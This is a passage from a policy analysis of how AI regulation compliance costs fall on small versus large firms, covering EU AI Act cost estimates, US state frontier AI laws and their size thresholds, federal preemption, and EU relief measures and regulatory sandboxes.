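Even if the estimate were far too low, the duties would still be a minor cost for the largest developers. For a developer with €61 million, the higher compliance cost would be one of its largest expenses. Lawmakers can't safely use the 2023 estimate to argue for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP unless they also keep the duties light at that level.

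Three industry groups called the official estimate of 333 hours for the proposed federal reporting rule far too low, according to AEI. The head of a crypto payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which seems too high. Even if the work took 1,140 hours, the largest of the AI-generated estimates, $570,000 would come to $500 an hour.

### Costs that the estimates leave out

A four-week wait for outside testers can cost more than the testing. A start-up with no revenue that spends €500,000 a month would spend about €460,000 during the wait, more than half of the total cost The Future Society estimates for a small model. The delay hurts an established company less because it can keep selling its previous model. Developers can avoid some of the delay by starting the tests while they finish other work, but they may have to test again if they change the model late.

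Delays get longer if there are too few auditors. BSI was still waiting for permission to do AI Act assessments when it published its prices in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) proposed a transitional rule to make a shortage of assessment bodies less likely when the duties start. In a shortage, a large developer can pay more than twice the standard rate for BSI's dedicated review, while a start-up may have to wait in the ordinary queue.

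Vague rules also add to costs. Technical standards define what counts as good enough, but those for high-risk systems were late. The Commission surveyed companies that had signed up to prepare early for the AI Act and concluded that costs would be 34 percent higher without standards. That average seems to treat the 40 percent of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among those who gave one, the average works out at about 57 percent. Nearly half of the respondents were large companies, so the results are less informative about start-ups.

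The cost of liability is harder to estimate. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The cap doesn't rise with revenue, so one maximum fine would cost a company with $500 million in sales 0.2 percent of revenue, and a company with $50 billion 0.002 percent. Because developers can be fined for breaking their promises, they also have a reason to promise less. A small developer with few lawyers may find it harder to judge which promises are safe to make.

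Disclosure could hurt or help small developers. Companies told the Commission during its early consultations that keeping detailed records might expose trade secrets, and a small developer may have only one valuable technique to protect. Casper and colleagues also mention the security risk of sharing sensitive information with regulators. But a small developer can copy the testing methods and safety frameworks that the largest developers have to publish, which saves it some of the fixed cost of developing its own.

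### Where the 17 percent figure comes from

The EU's high-risk rules can apply to a company that never trains a large model, such as one that builds a hiring tool on another company's model. The most quoted estimate of the rules' cost, 17 percent, comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission paid for before it proposed the AI Act.

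The researchers listed the tasks in each requirement, estimated the minutes each would take, and valued that time at €32 an hour. They then added the costs of staff and purchases.

| Requirement | Hours | Extra staff and purchases | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | None | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | 5% of a data officer's time | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | None | €3,627 |
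| Human oversight | 27 | 10% of a data scientist's time, software | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | 5% of a data scientist's time, security tests | €10,733 |
| Total | 343 | | €29,277 |

The estimated compliance cost of €29,277 a year is 17.2 percent of the estimated one-time cost of €170,000 to build a typical AI system. Over five years, compliance could cost nearly as much as building the system, unless the work gets easier after the first year.

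The 17 percent figure depends heavily on the €32 wage, which people from the industry told the researchers was too low. At twice that wage, the figure rises to about 31 percent. But it also assumes that a company does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues thought IT companies might already do half of it, since a company that sells software usually checks that it works.

The 17 percent figure can't show whether the rules are harder on small firms, because the researchers assumed, for simplicity, that compliance costs grow in proportion to the value of the system. Under that assumption, compliance costs about €2,900 a year for a €17,000 system and €293,000 for a €1.7 million system. The Future Society assumed almost the opposite, which is why its result was regressive. Neither group measured compliance costs at real companies.

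The Commission was still using these numbers in November 2025. It put the cost of documentation and information for a high-risk system at €8,000, the sum of the two matching rows in the table. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence on compliance costs for estimating the savings from several of its other proposals.

### How 17 percent became €31 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank wary of technology regulation, estimated that the AI Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the institute that led the study the estimate drew on, says the think tank probably took 17 percent of all AI investment in Europe. The study's high forecast of that investment for 2021 to 2025 was about €182 billion, and 17.2 percent of that is €31 billion.

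The heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems, though. Renda and colleagues assumed these were 10 percent of the market and subtracted the cost of work companies already did. On those assumptions, compliance would cost €2.4 billion over the same five years, or €4.4 billion with certification.

The 10 percent share of systems counted as high-risk was also an assumption. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), based on answers from 113 European AI start-ups, put the share of their systems that would count as high-risk at 33 to 50 percent. AI start-ups probably work on sensitive uses more often than other businesses do, and they had a reason to exaggerate while lawmakers were still writing the text. If the true share were 40 percent, the cost without certification would be four times as high, at about €10 billion, which is still a third of the think tank's figure.

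### The cost of a quality system

The bigger threat to a small company is the quality management system that the AI Act requires from developers of high-risk AI systems. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get its first product approved, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. These estimates came mainly from one expert at Philips who worked on medical software. Six of the 11 people who gave feedback at a workshop thought they were the most realistic available.

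The researchers assumed that half of the set-up cost for smaller companies was fixed and the rest grew with the number of staff. The table applies their method to companies of three sizes, all starting without a quality system.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

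A company with ten employees would pay about six or seven times as much per person as one with 100. The exact ratio depends on the assumed half, but a tiny company can't easily reduce the cost of annual audits or of the person who maintains the system.

These costs led to another popular claim, that the AI Act would cut a small firm's profits by 40 percent. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated this by assuming sales of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent, which gives a profit of €1 million. He then used the Center for Data Innovation's figure of €400,000 for one product. CEPS thinks the Center added the top of the set-up range to a year of maintenance. In later years, maintenance alone would take about 7 percent of that profit. But most small European firms are much smaller than Voss assumed. A company with sales of €1 million and the same margin earns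 €100,000, so it would lose €300,000 in the first year.

Supporters and critics also disagreed about whether to count the quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is probably true of medical device makers and large manufacturers, but less likely for a three-year-old start-up that sells hiring software.

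DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, warned in March 2026 that a small company could face initial costs of up to €319,000, which matches the 2021 figure for a company with 50 employees. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a newer estimate that applying the Act's technical standards would cost small firms about €200,000 a year, which would be almost three times the maintenance cost in the 2021 study. The article also says that Europe's standards bodies planned about 35 standards and that companies need six to 12 months to apply one.

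Audits now cost more than the 2021 study assumed. It estimated that auditing a quality system would take 21 to 42 days at €1,550 a day, or €32,550 to €65,100 in total. At BSI's rate, the same number of days would cost about €50,000 to €100,000. BSI gives the smallest companies a 20 percent discount, but they would still pay more than the study estimated. Many companies can avoid this expense, however, because the final AI Act lets developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems.

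### Depending on someone else's model

A company that adapts another developer's model also needs information only the original developer has, such as where the training data came from and how the model fails. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) said this information was hard to get for high-risk systems, particularly when they used open-source models. A start-up may therefore have to choose between a free model with poor records and a paid model with better records from a large developer. If customers care about compliance, this could move business toward the large developers even if every start-up can afford its own paperwork.

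Some companies may avoid regulated uses. A few people interviewed for the 2021 study said they might not build high-risk systems, and 16 percent of the start-ups in the Hub France IA survey were considering leaving the EU or stopping AI development. Truckers made stronger threats before the logging mandate, and most don't seem to have carried them out. But a software start-up can switch products more easily than a trucker can switch jobs, so some start-ups may drop hiring or medical tools without closing or moving.

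### Official and AI-generated estimates for California

California's privacy rules affect businesses that use AI, including many that don't build it. The rules require companies to assess the risks of some uses of personal data and to let people opt out of automated systems for important decisions, such as hiring or lending. AEI compared the state's estimates of the work involved with estimates from the same three AI models it used for the federal reporting rule, telling each model to act as a company's compliance officer.

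| Hours of work | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18 to 36 | 40 to 150 | 150 to 240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |

AEI concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but its evidence is thin. It relies on estimates from chatbots, which have no experience filling in the forms, and ChatGPT's estimate for automated decisions was mostly below the official one. The three models' estimates agreed more for later years, when all of them were considerably higher than the state's. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. A 2018 GAO review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

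California assumed that a company's own staff would do the risk assessment for an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total. AEI notes that many small businesses would have to hire someone. Outside cybersecurity consultants charge about $148 an hour, which raises the total to $17,760, so a small business could pay 2.6 times as much as a large one for the same work. If Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours are right, the outside help would cost $59,000 to $86,000 in the first year. That is less than 1 percent of sales for a business that sells $10 million a year, but 6 to 9 percent for one that sells $1 million.

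## Size thresholds in United States AI laws

State lawmakers writing safety rules for frontier AI have mostly dealt with compliance costs by exempting smaller companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, all with the same two thresholds. A company has some duties once it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and heavier ones if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Laws on the use of AI in hiring and lending set much lower thresholds, or none.

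### From SB 1047 to a revenue test

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a main threshold of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million and another for fine-tuning (training an existing model further), according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anyone who spent at least $10 million on compute to fine-tune a large model could have become responsible for the result. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies renting out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

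Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The laws that followed still focus on expensive models but require much less of their developers.

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, has these definitions:

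- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.
- A large frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of its affiliates.

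New York first passed a version of its law with a $100 million cost test, then replaced that test with California's definitions in March 2026 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois uses the same thresholds in SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The Illinois column below is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one signed, so some details may have changed.

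| | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |
| Trigger for lighter duties | None | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Trigger for heavier duties | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
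| Main heavier duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Published risk framework, summaries of risk assessments | Same as SB 53, plus a registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

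SB 1047's fines would have grown with the cost of the model, so they would have been about as heavy for a $100 million project as for a $1 billion one. The three later laws instead cap fines at fixed amounts.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three enacted laws and supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

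### What the two tiers cost

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has little paperwork. When it releases a model, it has to publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Most developers already publish this in the document that accompanies a new model, which is enough under all three laws. The developer also has to report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The California and Illinois laws, but not New York's, also forbid it to retaliate against employees who raise concerns, and in California an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores the paperwork risks little.

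A large developer also has to maintain its risk framework, review it every year, and send the state regular risk summaries. If this work cost as much as The Future Society estimated for a model of 10^26 FLOP, it would take about 0.3 percent of revenue at a company with revenue at the $500 million threshold. The earlier stress test assumed a cost 15 times as large, which would take 4 or 5 percent of revenue. Such a company would notice that expense but could probably afford it.

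Illinois adds the most expensive duty, an independent audit every year. The auditor has to see unredacted documents, check whether the company followed its own framework and assess its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The bill also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form, so that others can check claims about models more easily. This publishing requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to algorithmic enforcement.

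New York and Illinois charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running the program, but neither law specifies what the shares are based on. If an office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.004 percent for one with $50 billion. Regulators could still avoid this disparity by basing the shares on revenue.

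### Which companies fall on each side

Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that SB 53 governs. All four probably belong in the top tier. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are far above the revenue threshold, so each also belongs there if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The lighter tier can cover a start-up with plenty of investment and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had a product, would fall into this tier if it trained a large enough model. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported 2025 revenue far below $500 million, so on those figures they would have had the lighter duties at most.

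The affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no revenue. It applies only where one company controls another or both have the same owner, so a start-up can take a minority investment from Amazon without taking on Amazon's revenue. The test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales jump from $100 million to $5 billion stays in the lighter tier until January.

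This design gives the start-up investors much of what they asked for. Appenzeller and Perault wanted a revenue threshold, and under this one a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research can stay in the lighter tier until its revenue reaches the threshold. That developer would exceed the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The revenue test is better at identifying companies that can pay for compliance than at identifying companies whose models are dangerous.

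### How many models will cross the thresholds

No model on the market had been trained with 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023. CSIS, citing Epoch AI, counts three that had reached it by May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of three is probably too low, because it includes no model from Google or Anthropic, which Kodama and Chen list as covered, and because developers often don't publish their training compute.

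Forecasters expect the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to rise quickly. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It warns that a rule meant for a handful of systems would then impose risk frameworks and audits on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

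These forecasts count models, but the burden on competition depends on how many companies make them. Ten companies that each released five large models a year would reach 200 in four years without any small firm making one. Under the state laws, a newcomer that crosses the 10^26 threshold also has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The forecasts are therefore a stronger argument against laws that use compute alone than against laws that also consider revenue.

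A lower compute threshold would cover newcomers sooner. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and that Sacks expects it to cover much smaller start-ups eventually. If 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million, 10^25 cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. Whether the bill would hurt them depends on the duties it imposes and on whether it also has a revenue test.

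Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Their median forecast was that it would capture a nearly constant number of models, 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

If a threshold moves with the world's largest training run, a rival's secret run could change a developer's legal status, and a model could fall outside the law without becoming any safer. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The statute directs it to prefer tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and a moving threshold does poorly on both criteria. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature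 would have to vote to raise or lower the thresholds. Other states may not follow if California does change them, though the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that California's choices will influence AI rules elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning and cheap models

The three laws count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other major changes. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping just below 10^26 and finishing the training later. But California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a company that adapts someone else's model probably doesn't qualify. The table applies this reading to hypothetical cases.

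| Case | Compute the company uses itself | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered |
| Fine-tunes another company's open-weight model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 | Not covered |
| Trains a small model on the outputs of another company's large one | 10^25 | Not covered |

The second case is good for competition, because most start-ups that adapt open-weight models have nothing to report. It is also a loophole, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and the company that does it has no duties under these laws. SB 1047 would have covered the most expensive fine-tuning, but not a project using 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 million.

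The third case is distillation. The first version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of worries about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but legislators dropped the clause. CSIS thinks naming one technique may not have helped much, because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million. At the price above, that would buy about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of the threshold.

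Two other proposals address cheap models. A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, covers developers that spend more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on all their models in a year. It could therefore cover a cheap model from a well-funded laboratory but exclude a start-up whose whole budget is $5 million. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required the state's attorney general to propose a plan if smaller developers became dangerous, but extending the law to them would still have required new legislation.

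In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The thresholds therefore protect small firms from compliance costs fairly well, but are much less effective at covering every dangerous model.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the largest companies have made voluntary commitments instead. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

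The accord creates no duty for anyone else, and the six can easily afford an auditor. If they honor it, they bear a cost that their smaller rivals avoid, which reduces their advantage instead of entrenching it.

That could change if the commitments spread. Business customers may come to expect an audit report from every supplier. Courts in negligence cases often treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a start-up without an auditor might look careless. Congress could also turn the minimum standards into law. This would cost the six little but could be expensive for small developers unless they were exempt.

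The accord could also make it harder for small developers to find auditors. Few firms know how to audit a frontier developer, and six rich clients now need an auditor within months. Illinois will add to the demand starting in 2028.

### Hiring and lending laws reach small firms

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at frontier developers. Some governments already regulate those uses, and their rules can cover very small companies.

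New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or screen job candidates. They must have had the tool independently audited for racial and gender bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law has no exemption for small employers, but the city's rules let employers share an audit. A vendor can pool its customers' data and pay for one audit, which spreads much of the fixed cost. An employer can rely on that audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

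The law also applies only if the software replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted the required notice. Some of the others may not use such tools or may have decided that the law doesn't cover them, so the study can't give a violation rate. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

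Because so few employers appear to follow the law, few small employers can have paid much under it. Strict enforcement would raise their costs, and the city could automate part of it, for instance by using software to check whether employers' websites are missing audit summaries.

Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, which covered decisions on jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, included a size exemption. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not have to write a risk management policy or carry out its own impact assessments, though it still had to tell people when AI was involved in such a decision. A company lost the exemption if it trained the system on its own data, so a lender with ten employees that tuned a credit model on its past loans would have had the same duties as a national bank.

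Colorado lawmakers postponed the start of the act from February to June 2026, and that year the state passed a different statute on automated decisions, SB 26-189. The Center for Data Innovation groups it with rules on how people use a system rather than how developers build it. The state's rules have also become a test of federal power, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over them in October 2026.

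### The state of federal preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to pass a preemption statute.

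Congress has several draft AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, uses California's definition of a frontier model. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute post about it, argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced state rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written after the November elections, says that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch. The result could be no law or, as Londono thinks possible, a modest compromise.

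The patchwork is less of a problem for laws on frontier AI than for laws on AI use. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three state frontier laws as a coherent regime with shared scope and definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes an emerging common model. California and Illinois bar their cities from adding rules for frontier developers. All three states can accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would also let a developer satisfy its entire act by complying with a federal law, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

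The effect of federal preemption on small firms depends on which state laws it replaces. If it covers only laws on frontier AI models, it would spare a few large developers some duplicate reports. It might also remove the exemptions that now protect smaller developers if the federal thresholds are lower. A 60-person company that uses software to screen job applicants in Denver and New York City would benefit only if Congress also overrode the laws on hiring software.

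## Relief for smaller companies in European Union law

American states mostly exempt smaller AI developers from the heavier duties. The European Union more often keeps the duties but gives smaller companies simpler forms, lower fees and smaller fines. A small company therefore remains responsible for a dangerous product, but it also still pays much of the fixed cost of compliance.

### Audits for platforms with 45 million users

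The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the main exception because it imposes its most expensive duties only on the biggest services. Under Article 33, the European Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. Article 37 requires these services to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains, and to pay for it themselves. Article 19 exempts platforms with fewer than 50 staff and yearly sales of up to €10 million from most ordinary platform duties, such as running a complaints system. Platforms that outgrow these limits keep the exemption for another 12 months.

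A duty that starts at 45 million users can hardly keep a newcomer out of the market, but it can apply to platforms without much money. Wikipedia is covered, although the charity that runs it has a yearly budget of only about $200 million.

Little is public about what the audits cost. If an audit cost €3 million, that would be 1.3 percent of revenue for a platform that earned €5 a year from each of 45 million users, but less than a thousandth of a percent for Google. The Commission also charges these platforms for supervision, but Article 43 caps the fee at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income.

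Large accounting firms do much of the auditing. EY, one of the four biggest, wrote the reports on Google Search and Pinterest that *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites. The work suits such firms because auditors have to judge compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the DSA helped lay the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry. If that industry develops by serving the world's richest companies, its prices may be too high for a small AI developer, although its growth would also ease the shortage of auditors.

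### The AI Act's tier for the largest models

The AI Act classifies general-purpose AI models by what they can do, regardless of the developer's size. Article 3 defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, the developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

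In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" covers risks from the most advanced abilities of AI models that could have a significant impact across the EU market. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Under Article 52, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception.

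The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and there is no revenue test. A start-up with no sales that spent about $10 million on a training run could therefore be subject to the full set of duties. The Commission could prevent this by changing the threshold, which does not require a new law.

Companies that adapt someone else's model are much less likely to take on a provider's obligations. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

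The Code of Practice follows the same division. All developers of general models can sign its chapters on transparency and copyright, while the safety chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. That chapter says smaller companies should have simplified ways to comply, which may include skipping some reports, and lets them ask the Commission's AI Office for help. A small developer would probably have to work out with the AI Office how much it can leave out.

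The EU's definition of a small company may also cover some very rich ones. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in turnover or up to €43 million in assets. A laboratory with 50 researchers, billions in funding and no revenue would probably count, as long as no large company owned too much of it.

### Lighter duties for makers of high-risk systems

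Smaller makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, get more specific help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended part of this help to "small mid-caps". These companies are too big to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets.

| Relief in the AI Act | Article | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
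|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management system in proportion to size | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some parts of that system | 63 | Yes, if independent | No |
| Lower fees for outside assessment | 62 | Yes | No |
| Free access to sandboxes | 58 | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fine for banned practices | 99 | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fine for most other breaches | 99 | Yes | Yes |

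In the American wage data, firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of wages on compliance. If European firms are similar, the extension reaches the companies that most need it. However, a separate agreement from June 2026 sets the limit at 1,000 staff for some other laws, including financial ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). A company with 800 staff could therefore be a small mid-cap under those laws and a large company under the AI Act.

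The quality system is the biggest expense for a very small company, so Article 63 may be the most valuable relief. Before the omnibus, only firms with fewer than ten staff could use it. It still excludes SMEs with "partner" or "linked" enterprises, usually those in which another company owns at least 25 percent. EU rules make exceptions for venture capital funds, so most start-ups should qualify, but one with a large corporate investor may not.

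Article 62 requires assessment bodies to reduce their fees in proportion to a company's size. If the standard fee for an assessment is €50,000 regardless of company size, a company with ten staff would pay €4,000 per employee even after BSI's 20 percent discount, while a company with 100 staff would pay €500 per employee at the full price.

The fine caps provide better relief. For most companies, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs it is whichever is lower.

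| Company | Yearly turnover | Maximum for banned practices (€35 million or 7%) | Maximum for most other breaches (€15 million or 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €10 million | €0.7 million | €0.3 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million | €3 million |
| Larger company | €200 million | €35 million | €15 million |

A growing company therefore still loses relief abruptly at two points. The lower caps on fines also exclude developers of general-purpose models, which are fined under Article 101. A start-up with €10 million in sales could in theory be fined €15 million under that article, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

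### What the omnibus delayed and what began in August 2026

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the old date could raise costs significantly.

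MyBusinessFuture's *EU Digital Omnibus in Trilogue* (2026) puts the promised savings at €6 billion by 2029. This figure seems to cover the wider digital package, which also changes privacy rules, so the AI part would save less.

The rules for general-purpose AI models weren't delayed. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The European Commission calls its technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice", so fines are probably not imminent. Its early attention has gone to the largest developers. In November, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

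Labelling duties under Article 50 began on the same day and apply to companies of every size. Companies have to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A notice costs little, but marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it is harder, and companies with products already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do it. A start-up that builds on a large developer's model may be able to rely on that developer's marks.

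### Who gets into the sandboxes

An AI regulatory sandbox is a supervised program in which a company develops and tests a system before selling it. Participants can use the resulting documents as evidence that they comply with the AI Act, and authorities won't fine them for breaking it if they follow the authorities' guidance in good faith. Participants still have to pay for any harm they cause to others.

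Few AI regulatory sandboxes are open. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that Spain's was the only one running as of August 2025 and that it began with 12 high-risk systems. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still gives a total of one for May 2026, but may be relying on the August 2025 count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark's as operational in May 2025, so the total depends partly on what counts as a sandbox under the AI Act. Germany ran a pilot with two medical AI products and published its final report in March 2026, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

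It isn't clear how many of the Spanish participants are small companies. Critics cited by The Regulatory Review doubt that small firms have the legal expertise to apply and deal with supervisors. Supporters point to the UK's sandbox for financial start-ups, where, according to the Future of Life Institute, companies that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator had selected those companies, and companies good enough to get in and finish might have raised more money anyway.

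Even a successful program would reach few companies directly, since 12 systems in each of the 27 countries would make 324 places. The bigger benefit may come from what supervisors learn. Spain's authority, for example, used its experience to publish compliance guidelines that any company can read.

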